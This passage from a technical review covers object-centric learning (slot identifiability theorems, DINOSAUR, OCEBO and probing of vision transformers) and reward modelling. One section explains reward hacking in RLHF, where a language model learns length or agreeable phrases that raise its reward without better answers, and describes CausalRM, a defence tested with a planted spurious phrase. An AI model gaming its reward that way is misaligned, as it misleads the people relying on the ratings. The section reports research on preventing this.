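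Learning from before-and-after pairs doesn't require this independence if each intervention may shift only one output. Suppose the encoder is linear, and someone turns the dimmer without moving the lamp. One output then can't depend on brightness, so it depends on position alone. The other can still be a mixture, such as $p + b$. If someone also slides the lamp without touching the dimmer, that mixture breaks the rule because both outputs would shift. The encoder therefore needs both kinds of pair to recover position and brightness, up to order and scale.

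The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis suggests that changes confined to a few variables may occur naturally, without an experimenter. If most natural changes are like this, a learner can prefer the representation in which the fewest variables change. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) makes this kind of sparsity its central principle. A robot can also act to produce before-and-after pairs in which one thing has changed, whereas photographs collected from the web rarely come in such pairs.

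### The theorems about slots

All these routes assume something about how the hidden variables vary. Brady and colleagues note that such assumptions can be enough for disentanglement but don't ensure that a model will cope with new combinations of those variables. Ensuring that requires restricting how the variables produce the image, as the theorems about objects do.

The earliest of them is the 2023 proof by Brady and colleagues. It assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object, and it also needs a condition called irreducibility, which prevents a single slot from holding two objects. Irreducibility is defined by counting the independent ways in which pixels can change. If a ball can only slide sideways, each half can change in one way, and the whole ball can also change in only one way because the halves move together, whereas two balls that slide separately can change in two independent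 ways. A slot's pixels count as one object if, however they are divided into two groups, the count for the whole is smaller than the sum of the counts for the groups.

The proof relies on each slot having limited space. Say a scene holds a ball and a cube with three properties each, and the model has two slots of three numbers each. Suppose one slot held the left half of the ball and the left half of the cube. Each half depends on all of its object's properties, so the slot would need six numbers but has only three. Some of the information would have to go into the other slot. Pixels would then depend on two slots, but the theorem requires a decoder in which each pixel depends on at most one.

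This argument requires the model's slots to have exactly as many numbers in total as the scene has properties, but working models usually have more. Brady and colleagues trained three existing object-centric architectures with slots of 16 numbers on objects with five properties. The slots matched the true objects better when reconstruction was accurate and few pixels depended on several slots, as the theory predicts. But the slots also stored some information about other objects, apparently because they had spare capacity.

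*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) addresses new combinations of object states. Its theorem requires the training images to show every possible state of each object, but not every combination of states. This is the coverage condition behind the count of 100 types. For example, a ball and a cube might always appear at similar heights in training, while the test shows the ball high and the cube low. The training combinations must also form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also in the set.

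Wiedemer and colleagues keep the earlier conditions on pixels and irreducibility and place two requirements on the model. The first is that the decoder must be additive, meaning it draws each slot separately and sums the pictures. A decoder that has learned to draw a high ball and a low cube can then draw them together. The encoder is not guaranteed to handle the new combination, because its training images included nothing like it. The second requirement is therefore a consistency loss. The model swaps slots between two training images, draws the resulting scene, and encodes the drawing, and the loss penalizes any change in the slots. Under these conditions, the model recovers the objects in every combination, up to order and an invertible function inside each slot, as in the 2023 proof.

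Ordinary Slot Attention doesn't meet these requirements, because the softmax over its masks makes the slots interact and because the slots start from random values. Wiedemer and colleagues measured how well each slot predicted its object's true properties in simple scenes of two non-overlapping shapes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Slot Attention scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.81 on new ones. An additive decoder raised the score on new combinations to 0.83, the consistency loss raised it to 0.92, and fixed starting values raised it to 0.94.

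An additive decoder can't represent a lamp that lights a table, because the lamp changes how the table looks. *Interaction Asymmetry* relaxes this restriction. Its principle is that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. To make "complex" precise, Brady and colleagues use the derivatives of the image with respect to the hidden variables. They prove results for three levels of interaction between slots:

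| Highest interaction allowed between slots | What this permits in a pixel |
|---|---|
| None | The pixel depends on one slot |
| First order | Contributions from different slots add up |
| Second order | Products of one variable from each of two slots |

If $r$ is the share of light that the table reflects, a pixel of lit tabletop can have the value $b \times r$. This product is a second-order interaction, which the theory now allows between the lamp's slot and the table's. But light also weakens with distance, and that effect isn't a simple product of the lamp's position and the table's. At each level, the variables within a slot must interact in a more complex way than the level allows between slots, and the derivatives must meet a technical independence condition. The model then recovers the slots up to the usual ambiguity, and the result extends to new combinations.

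Enforcing the conditions exactly takes too much computation for images, so Brady and colleagues approximate them by adding two penalties to the training of a transformer without Slot Attention. One penalises pixels whose attention is spread over several slots, and the other discourages the slots from storing more than they need. On Sprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the score for grouping pixels by object rose from 80.5 without the penalties to 93.6 with them, compared with 89.2 for Slot Attention with its usual decoder. On CLEVR6 the penalised transformer scored 96.5 and Slot Attention 97.0. A training penalty can therefore push a fairly general network towards separate objects without building that structure into the architecture. This fits Sutton's advice better than a dedicated module does, though the penalty is still based on the assumption that objects exist.

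### From theorem to trained model

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025), the latest work in this series, examines whether the structure belongs in the encoder, where Slot Attention puts it, or in the decoder. It compares the two under the same assumptions about how slots interact. Because a decoder takes slots as input, a designer can forbid complex interactions between them everywhere, including in combinations that never occurred in training. The matching rule for an encoder, which takes pixels as input, applies only along the surface that possible images form within the space of all pixel values, and nobody knows the shape of that surface where training images are missing.

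Brady and colleagues prove that away from this surface the encoder's first and second derivatives at a point can take almost any values, provided the number of pixel values in the image is at least the cube of the number of hidden variables. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, enough for 53 variables. They conclude that designers generally can't build the required bias into an encoder.

They tested this on realistic synthetic pictures of animals, using 32 animals and 10 backgrounds, and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. Every encoder was nearly perfect on familiar combinations. On unfamiliar pairings of animal and background, encoders trained with labels scored close to 0%, whether Slot Attention or an ordinary transformer produced the slots. A transformer trained without labels reached 7.9%. On new pairings of animal and texture, scores ranged from 53%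 to 65%. On new pairs of animals that never overlapped, they were at least 95.9%, as one might expect, since the slots do not interact in this case.

Two approaches improved on the poor scores. The first was pretraining on very large image collections. Encoders trained this way, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, did well on both hard tests, though pretraining helped less with textures. Defenders of scale can count this as a success, but these encoders had probably already seen many of the animals against many kinds of background.

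The other way was to use the decoder. Brady and colleagues let the model adjust its slots until the decoder's drawing matched the new image, or trained the encoder on the decoder's drawings of recombined slots. On new backgrounds, training on recombined slots greatly improved results without extra data, and adjusting the slots improved them further. Recombination couldn't help with textures, because animal and texture shared a slot, just as shape and colour do in the count of 100 types, but adjusting the slots still helped. In further tests, less constrained transformer decoders also generalized to some extent, so the explicit restrictions may not always be necessary. The scenes were simple, and Brady and colleagues say scaling the approach to harder ones remains an open problem.

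A grouping module in the encoder by itself gives developers little assurance that a model will handle new combinations. The methods with better theoretical support need a good decoder, and adjusting the slots for each new image adds computation.

The theorems also don't establish how many images a model needs, which matters most to the advocates' case. Identifiability concerns a learner that knows the exact distribution of the training data, as if it had infinitely many images. The theorems assume that training reaches the best possible solution and that the true image-forming process belongs to the class they cover. When these assumptions hold only roughly, the proofs don't bound how far the recovered variables may drift from the true ones. A structured model could be identifiable and still need more images than a transformer to reach a given accuracy.

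Recovering the right variables doesn't guarantee better performance on a task either. The mixed outputs $p + b$ and $p - b$ contain the same information as $p$ and $b$, and one more network layer can separate them. With enough data, a predictor can do equally well with either pair. Any advantage of the separated form has to come from easier learning, better behaviour when conditions change, or people being able to read and adjust it.

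Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentanglement helps models learn from few labels by dividing each model's accuracy with 100 labelled examples by its accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably have better ratios. They warn against reading too much into this, because few of their models had separated the factors well. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report that existing methods for generalizing to new environments, many inspired by causal reasoning, don't consistently beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks.

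## The case for adding structure to pretrained models

Many researchers who build object-centric models no longer train the whole network. They take a large encoder pretrained on millions of images and add a small module that sorts its features into slots. This is a middle position in the dispute, because the features come from training at scale, as Sutton would want, and people design only the step that divides them into parts. Researchers have tried something similar with language models, separating causal from non-causal factors at the end of a pretrained network.

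### DINOSAUR

The model that established this approach is DINOSAUR, from *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen vision transformer turns the image into $N$ patch features $h_1, \dots, h_N$. "Frozen" means that its weights don't change while the rest of the model trains. It learned them earlier from the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, using a method called DINO that needs no labels.
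2. A small network adjusts each feature, and Slot Attention groups the results into $K$ slots.
3. A decoder handles each slot separately, as in the original Slot Attention model, but for each position $i$ and slot $k$ it predicts a feature $\hat{y}_{i,k}$ instead of a colour, along with a mask weight $m_{i,k}$.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between the combined prediction and the encoder's own features:

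$$y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{i,k}\,\hat{y}_{i,k}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert y_i - h_i \rVert^2$$

A toy example shows why reconstructing features works better than reconstructing pixels. Four patches from a photograph of a zebra show a black stripe with brightness 0, a white stripe with brightness 10, shaded ground with brightness 1 and sunlit ground with brightness 9. The model has two slots, and each must redraw all its patches using a single number. Grouping the patches by brightness, with the dark ones in one slot and the bright ones in the other, gives a total squared error of 1. Grouping them by object, with the zebra in one slot and the ground in the other, gives 82, so reconstructing pixels favours the wrong grouping. Now suppose the pretrained encoder has a feature that is high on animals, with values of 8 on the black stripe, 9 on the white stripe, 1 on the shaded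 ground and 2 on the sunlit ground. Grouping by object then gives an error of 1, and grouping by brightness gives 49.

Real slots hold hundreds of numbers, so the pull towards brightness is weaker than this, but control experiments support the explanation. In one, Slot Attention received pretrained features as input but still had to reconstruct pixels, and it produced striped masks. In another, a convolutional encoder was trained from scratch to reconstruct pretrained features, and it performed about as well as the version with a pretrained encoder. Slots therefore progressed from toy scenes to photographs mainly because the reconstruction target changed. The target features did not have to come from DINO. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that often show dozens of objects, targets from three different pretraining methods gave FG-ARI scores between 40 and 41, and a fourth gave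 37.7.

The decoder affects what the model treats as an object. The simple decoder described above tends to separate individuals. A more powerful transformer decoder, which predicts the features one patch at a time, tends to put things of the same kind, such as two people standing together, into one slot. On MOVi-C, the simple decoder scored 66.0 in FG-ARI and the transformer 55.7, but the transformer produced tighter masks, with an mBO of 42.4 against 35.0. The pretrained features contain information about both kinds of grouping, but the reconstruction loss doesn't specify which one the user wants.

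DINOSAUR was competitive with mainstream computer vision methods that also used no human labels, though not always better. It put a correct box around at least one object in 67.2% of images from a COCO subset, compared with 58.8% for TokenCut. It scored 37.2 at outlining and classifying objects in PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, while the best competing method scored 50.0. That method trained an extra segmentation network at full image resolution, while DINOSAUR's masks were only 14 × 14 patches.

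Slots can improve on whatever object grouping pretrained features already contain. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025), in *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, ran k-means, a simple clustering method, on the DINOv2 features of each COCO image and got 27.4 in FG-ARI and 24.7 in mBO. DINOSAUR, which applies slots to the same kind of frozen features, scored 42.5 and 28.8. The slots thus helped a good deal in separating objects (FG-ARI), but less in outlining them (mBO).

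### Video and image generation

The parts of an object usually move together, so video can help a model identify objects in ways that photographs can't. VideoSAUR, which Andrii Zadaianchuk and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the DINOSAUR recipe to each frame and uses the slots from one frame as the starting point for the next. It adds a second training target. The model compares each patch's pretrained features with those of every patch in a later frame, producing a map of where that part of the scene has probably moved. The decoder has to predict these maps from the slots. Patches on one moving car have similar maps, which encourages the model to store them in the same slot.

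Predicting motion doesn't guarantee that a slot will stay with the same object. SlotContrast, introduced in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, therefore adds a loss on the slots themselves. The loss rewards each slot for resembling the same slot in the next frame and penalises it for resembling any other, including slots from other videos in the batch. A slot that jumps from a ball to a cube raises the loss on both counts. Stable slots matter most for planning, since a model can hardly predict a ball's path if the ball keeps changing slots.

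Other researchers attach slots to a pretrained image generator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, uses text to guide this process through cross-attention layers, which bring information from the word vectors into the image features. Earlier systems fed slots into these layers in place of words, although the layers had been trained on text. Another system avoided this mismatch by training a diffusion model from scratch, but lost the benefit of pretraining.

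Akan and Yemez (2025), in *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Object-Centric Learning and Compositional Generation*, keep Stable Diffusion frozen and insert a new cross-attention layer after each existing one. Their model, SlotAdapt, feeds the slots into the new layers and trains only these layers and the slot module. The original text layers receive a single extra vector, an average of the slots or of the image features, which holds information about the whole scene, leaving the slots to represent objects. The training loss is the error in predicting the noise plus a label-free term that penalizes disagreement between the slot module's masks and the masks from one of the new layers.

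Akan and Yemez report better object discovery than DINOSAUR and two earlier diffusion-based systems. They also generate images from new combinations of slots on COCO, and they believe they are the first to do so successfully on photographs this varied. Recombining slots is useful for interpretability because it tests what a slot contains. If removing the lamp's slot removes the lamp and leaves the table unchanged, the slot represents the lamp, which a mask alone can't establish.

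### Transfer to unfamiliar images

A pretrained encoder works on many kinds of images, but a slot module trained on one dataset might not. Didolkar and colleagues tested this by training models on COCO and running them, without further training, on six other datasets with 18,874 images in total. The images ranged from synthetic textured solids to varied real photographs. They call the test zero-shot because it includes kinds of objects that were not in the slot module's training data, though the encoder's training images may well have included them.

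The slots transferred fairly well. The evaluation used simple linear predictors trained to read an object's category and position from its slot. Compared with models trained directly on each test dataset, the COCO model was 1% better on category and 11% worse on position, in relative terms.

Didolkar and colleagues trained DINOSAUR separately on COCO, PASCAL VOC and each of the other six datasets to find out which training images matter. Models trained on real photographs also worked on synthetic scenes, but those trained on synthetic scenes did poorly on photographs. PASCAL VOC transferred about as well as COCO, though it has fewer objects per image and a narrower range of them. The researchers conclude that the complexity of natural images matters more than their diversity.

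Performance on COCO itself levelled off at about 8,000 training images, and performance on the other datasets at about 16,000, although the experiment went up to roughly 240,000. This helps anyone with little data, but it also means that a developer can't improve a slot module of this kind simply by collecting more images, which is how most of deep learning has improved.

Didolkar and colleagues improved results by adapting the encoder, which had failed in the original DINOSAUR experiments. Slots had stopped tracking objects when the encoder's weights were allowed to change, because the same network supplied both the input and the target and could reduce its error by making its features easier to predict. Didolkar and colleagues instead trained one copy of the encoder and kept a second copy frozen as the target. They used smaller updates for the encoder because the untrained slot module initially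 sends it noisy gradients. On COCO, this raised FG-ARI from 42.5 to 48.5. Across the eight datasets, gains were as large as 11 points in FG-ARI and 5 in mBO.

Before fine-tuning, the encoder's features were similar for the heads of different people. Afterwards, they grouped a person's head with the same person's body. Even plain k-means then scored 34.0 in FG-ARI, up from 27.4. Training with a slot module can therefore make the general network it is built on more object-centred.

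The fine-tuned model, FT-DINOSAUR, still trails the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large model that learned to outline objects from 10 million images with more than a billion annotated masks. On the zero-shot datasets, SAM scored higher by an average of 8.3 points in FG-ARI and 30.7 in mBO. SAM can output as many masks as a scene requires, while slot models have a fixed number and miss many small objects. SAM generally did worse than FT-DINOSAUR when it used a smaller encoder and a fixed number of masks.

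### The ceiling set by a frozen target

Even when the encoder is fine-tuned, the copy that supplies the target stays frozen. Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping*, argue that this copy limits what the slots can learn. If the target gives two neighbouring cups identical features, a model can reproduce those features perfectly without telling the cups apart, and more images won't change that. They interpret the plateau at 16,000 images as a sign that the slot module has learned all it can from its target.

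The obvious remedy is to let the target improve along with the model. Many self-supervised methods do this with a moving average, in which the target's weights drift slowly towards those of the encoder in training:

$$\theta_{\text{target}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{target}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{encoder}}$$

With $m = 0.996$, each step moves the target 0.4% of the way toward the encoder. Didolkar and colleagues had tried this with a pretrained target and got worse results. Đukić and colleagues suspect that the pretrained features are the cause. These features are similar for the heads of two people, while slots are meant to separate the people. The easiest way to separate similar features is by their position in the image, so the encoder starts to store more about position and less about content. The moving average copies this shift into the target, and the next round increases it.

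This process ends in slot collapse, in which slots divide the image into blocks or bands by position, regardless of what the image shows. The stripes in the pixel experiments were an example. OCEBO, the model from Đukić and colleagues, is at particular risk of collapse because its encoder and target both start with random weights, so the target's features at first contain almost nothing worth reconstructing.

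OCEBO avoids collapse by ignoring the parts of the target that aren't yet informative. It takes two overlapping crops of a photograph and changes their colours and sharpness. For each patch in one crop, such as one showing a lamp's switch, the model finds the patches in the other crop with the most similar target features. The patch counts towards the loss only if the patch showing the same switch is among them and the search also succeeds in the other direction. About 10% of patches qualify in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and about 70% by epoch 200. The slots from one crop must predict the target's features for the other, which discourages the model from relying on position. The last stage of training freezes the target, because a constantly changing target leaves mask edges blurred.

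Without the filter, the slots collapsed, and FG-ARI on MOVi-E fell from 54.8 to 27.7. In another test, Đukić and colleagues dropped the slot loss from the main stage of training, leaving ordinary DINO pretraining on COCO, and added slots only at the end. All pixels went into one slot, and the score was 8.0. COCO's 118,000 images were too few for general pretraining to produce a usable target, but they were enough when training included the slots from the start.

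The largest version of OCEBO trained on 241,000 COCO images. DINOv2, the encoder behind its main rivals, had seen 142 million, nearly 600 times as many. Đukić and colleagues call the results comparable. Each cell below gives FG-ARI first and mBO second:

| Test dataset | OCEBO | DINOSAUR with DINOv2 | FT-DINOSAUR with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 63.1 / 27.3 | 67.0 / 34.5 | 71.3 / 44.2 |
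| MOVi-E | 66.8 / 22.1 | 71.1 / 24.2 | 71.1 / 29.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 22.4 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 37.2 | 24.0 / 37.6 |
| EntitySeg | 44.2 / 16.0 | 43.5 / 19.4 | 48.1 / 28.4 |

Calling OCEBO "comparable" to the original DINOSAUR is fair on FG-ARI, where it nearly matches DINOSAUR on three datasets and slightly beats it on EntitySeg, a set of varied real photographs. The description is generous on mBO. FT-DINOSAUR scores higher than OCEBO on every figure, partly because it has a stage of high-resolution training that OCEBO lacks.

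The evidence that OCEBO has removed the ceiling is also weak. Doubling the training set from 118,000 to 241,000 images, well beyond the size at which DINOSAUR stopped improving, raised FG-ARI by 12 points on MOVi-E and 2.7 on EntitySeg, but lowered mBO on MOVi-E by 3.7. Training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images gave worse results than training on COCO, probably because most ImageNet pictures show one large object in the centre. OCEBO therefore needs crowded scenes, and Đukić and colleagues say that assembling a much larger collection of them is an open problem.

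### A causal split in a reward model

The closest counterpart for causal variables comes from language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. If the preferred answer gets reward $r_w$ and the rejected one gets $r_l$, the standard loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Rewards of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer.

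A reward model can learn to favor features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or an agreeable opening phrase. The language model then learns to produce those features, so its rewards rise without its answers improving. This problem is known as reward hacking. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduces CausalRM, a small structured addition meant to prevent it.

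CausalRM takes the vector that the language model produces at the end of an answer and maps it to two shorter vectors, a "causal" one of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one of 512. Only the causal vector feeds into the reward. Three further pressures shape the split:

- The two vectors together must allow a decoder to reconstruct the original one, so the model can't simply discard information.
- A penalty on each vector limits how much it can store.
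- A second predictor, the adversary, tries to guess people's preferences from the non-causal vector. Its training signal reaches the rest of the network with the sign reversed, so the network learns to make the adversary fail.

Unlike DINOSAUR, CausalRM doesn't freeze the pretrained network, and all of its weights continue to train.

With a 7-billion-parameter language model, CausalRM picked the preferred answer in 70.1% of mathematical pairs like those in training, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. On five other sets of mathematical problems, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. But on MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard model led by 60.2% to 58.4%.

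The gains were clearer in tests aimed at false cues. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. In another test, they replaced the correct final answer in a mathematical solution with a wrong one and changed nothing else. CausalRM gave the altered solution a lower reward 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the standard model.

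It is less clear that the 128 numbers should be called "causal". In the altered dialogue data, the added phrase predicts which answer people preferred, so the adversary should remove it from the non-causal vector, while the ordinary preference loss favors keeping it in the causal one. The limit on storage may remove weak cues, but nothing in the training objective directly separates causes of preference from things that are only correlated with it. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors are identifiable, up to an invertible function, if the data come from environments across which the false cues vary enough and the learned vector stays the same. Their training procedure doesn't compare environments, so it doesn't ensure that these conditions hold.

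The extra parts cost little. On the same hardware, training took 6.5 hours for CausalRM and 6.2 for the standard model, an increase of about 5%. CausalRM also worked with language models of very different sizes:

| Parameters | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH | Mean of seven maths sets | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.0% | 51.8% | 74.5% | 0.8 hours |
| 7 billion | 81.7% | 58.4% | 81.1% | 6.5 hours |
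| 72 billion | 80.6% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 26.5 hours |

The standard 7-billion-parameter model averaged 78.7% over the same seven sets, so the causal split added 2.5 points with 18 minutes of training. Scaling CausalRM from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 2.0 points and took 20 hours of training.

### Does this refute the bitter lesson?

DINOSAUR partly supports Sutton's view, because its training target came from a general network trained at scale. Its designed part, the slot module, also brings a quick gain and then levels off, as Sutton said built-in knowledge does. A developer with ten times the budget would have little reason to spend it on that module.

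But Sutton also warned that built-in knowledge makes a system less able to use computation, and that hasn't happened here. The slot module sits on top of the encoder, so a developer can swap in a better encoder and retrain the module with little compute. When Didolkar and colleagues moved from DINO to DINOv2, FG-ARI on COCO rose from 40.3 to 42.5, even though the new encoder was a smaller network. That gain was modest given that DINOv2 was pretrained on about a hundred times as many images. Fine-tuning the encoder to work with slots raised the score further.

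OCEBO goes further in challenging Sutton's argument because it builds slots into pretraining itself. Its results suggest that structure can replace a lot of data when the goal is to find objects. But comparing its training data with DINOv2's 142 million images favors OCEBO, which was built only for that goal, whereas DINOv2's features have many other uses.

Relying on a pretrained model for most of the learning also limits how much the added structure can improve interpretability. Slots show how a system has divided a scene, but the encoder that produced the features is as opaque as before. If the encoder mistakes a shadow for a hole in the road, the slot will probably represent it as a separate hole. CausalRM's two vectors are even harder to interpret, because none of the 128 numbers has a label.

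To refute Sutton, a structured model would need to keep its lead over a general one as both grow. CausalRM would be a convenient test because it differs from a standard reward model by only a few small layers and takes almost the same time to train. But Yang and colleagues compared the two only at 7 billion parameters and report no standard reward model at 1.5 or 72 billion. CausalRM's 2.5-point advantage could grow with size, or vanish as Sutton would predict.

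## Whether scaled models find objects without slots

If a network already learns which patches belong to which object through ordinary training at scale, adding slots gains little. Some researchers have looked for this grouping inside general vision transformers. Others compare the masks from a large segmentation model, such as SAM, with those from slots.

### Reading objects out of a vision transformer

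To find out what a network's internal vectors contain, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train on those vectors while the network itself stays frozen. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, built a probe that takes the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that both lie on the same object:

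$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

The probe uses the learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ to project the two vectors into a much smaller space, takes the dot product of the projections, and converts it to a probability with $\sigma$. $W_2$ is $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped, so the order of the two patches doesn't affect the result.

The probe is quadratic, meaning it multiplies the two vectors together. A linear probe, which can only weight and add them, would fail even in a simple case. Suppose the network marks every patch on a ball with +1 and every patch on a cube with −1. Two ball patches add to 2, two cube patches to −2, and a mixed pair to 0, so no single threshold separates the matching pairs from the mixed one. The products are 1, 1 and −1, which a threshold at zero separates. Attention also compares patches by dot product, so a transformer could use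 a signal in this form to control which patches exchange information.

Li and colleagues trained their probes on ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The last column below shows how many of that baseline's errors the quadratic probe removed at each network's best layer:

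| Network | How it was trained | Accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching altered views of the same image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predicting ImageNet categories | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images to captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

All four are large vision transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the grouping. Li and colleagues credit the training objective, although the networks' training images also differed. Size mattered less than the type of training. DINOv2-Small scored 86.7%, above the much larger CLIP, and DINOv2-Giant scored 88.8%, slightly below DINOv2-Large.

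A network that recognised only categories would get many pairs right, because a patch of dog and a patch of chair can't belong to the same object. Li and colleagues checked for this with a probe that assigned each patch a category and then compared the categories. It did worse than the quadratic probe, which suggests that the vectors also distinguish individual objects. In an image with a red boat and three red cars, two of them identical, early layers grouped patches by surface appearance and middle layers by individual car, but late layers treated all the red cars as one group. In DINOv2-Large, accuracy peaked about 78% of the way through the network, so a system that uses only the final layer gets less accurate grouping.

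A network may not use all the information that a probe can decode from it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each vector that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained small segmentation modules on the altered vectors. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 out of 100, and the score for labelling regions by category fell from 44.1 to 39.2. The DINO loss, which training minimises, rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average signal of its true object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0, but the category score fell slightly to 43.6.

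These changes suggest that the network uses the grouping, but shuffling may also have damaged other information. Li and colleagues assume that the probe cleanly separates grouping from everything else in the vector, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They also say they haven't established a causal link between grouping and performance on later tasks, and that segmentation was the only such task they tried.

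Their experiments show that general training can teach a network a lot about objects, but they include no slot model, so they don't show whether slots would add anything. Slot models still have one advantage for interpretability, which is that they produce masks without labels. Researchers needed human-drawn outlines to train the probe that extracts the grouping from the general network.

### How far the grouping reaches

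Two patches picked at random from one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well just by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, reused the approach of Li and colleagues to measure how the estimated probability of "same object" changes with the distance $d$ between two patches of one object. The following curve fitted the results well:

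$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The first term shrinks with distance, leaving $c$ as a floor. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average probability on COCO photographs fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The fitted $\lambda$ was 5.5 patches, so the first term halves about every 3.8 patches. Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probability of 0.5 favours neither answer. At long range, the probe therefore slightly favoured classifying two patches of the same object as belonging to different objects.

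The probe does worst on large objects, because more of their patches are far apart. On ADE20K, it recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more. A network might therefore link the parts of a distant bus well but fail to link the front and back of a bus that fills the frame.

Some decline is unsurprising, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike, and Singal doesn't claim it as a discovery. The floor is more informative because it seems to depend on category. The probe correctly separated two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than two objects of different classes. With plain vector similarity, the gap was only about 5 to 6 points. This fits Đukić and colleagues' argument that a pretrained target limits what slots can learn.

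CLIP declined in the same way. In MAE the probe did little better than chance, as Li and colleagues' results would suggest. Singal, an independent researcher, tested only one layer and one probe per network in this comparison, and the fitted range varied with the choice of probe. The experiments also don't show what causes the decline. They do show that grouping can be poor despite 90.2% overall accuracy in the cases where a user would most want separate objects, such as large objects and several of the same kind.

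### Which property belongs to which object

A network must also attach properties to the right objects. The list "red, blue, ball, cube" describes a red ball beside a blue cube, but it describes a blue ball beside a red cube equally well. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of this ambiguity a representation resolves. They write $O$ for the list of objects present, each defined by its combination of properties, and $Z$ for the representation. The share of uncertainty about $O$ that $Z$ removes is

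$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. They estimated $H(O \mid Z)$ by training probes to predict from the representation which objects were present.

The test images each showed 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, which left 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which colour went with which shape. DINOv2-Large's single summary vector for the whole image resolved 19.4 bits (48.5%), so a system that uses only this vector loses more than half of that information. The full grid of dense features resolved 36.8 bits (92.2%).

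Overlapping objects made the task harder. When Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that objects in CLEVR scenes overlapped more, the share that a summary of the features resolved, after accounting for what the list of properties alone reveals, fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Singal found that occlusion did not affect patch grouping once object size was held constant, but that test measured whether patches belong together, not which colour belongs with which shape.

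Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, usually receive the full grid, but they still confuse properties. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) treats this as a separate type of error, in which a model identifies the objects correctly but assigns a colour, size or texture to the wrong one. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition for photographs that show several things of the same kind. A wrong answer counts as misbinding only if it is true of another of those things, as when a model calls a man's jacket green because the man next to him is wearing green. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish misbinding from a random mistake.

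Huang and colleagues warn that their probes measure what information can be decoded from a model, not whether the model uses it, which may explain why answers can be wrong even when the information is present. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of these errors in Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. They asked it to find, for example, a green T among green Ls and red Ts. The model's vectors for two objects were more alike if the objects shared a colour or shape, and its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Using the same code for "green" in every green object helps a network handle new combinations but also makes green objects easier to confuse.

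Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on the same tasks, one that answered directly and one that first pointed to every object by listing its coordinates, colour and shape. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly, but only the pointing version kept working when the images contained more targets, which should have made the search easier. After training on pictures of up to ten objects, the direct version's counting accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers, while the pointing version still counted well with 11 to 15 objects.

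The researchers also examined Molmo, a model already trained to point. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, it attended to the corresponding object. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with that for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. Pointing thus led the model to process objects one at a time, although its training did not directly supervise its attention.

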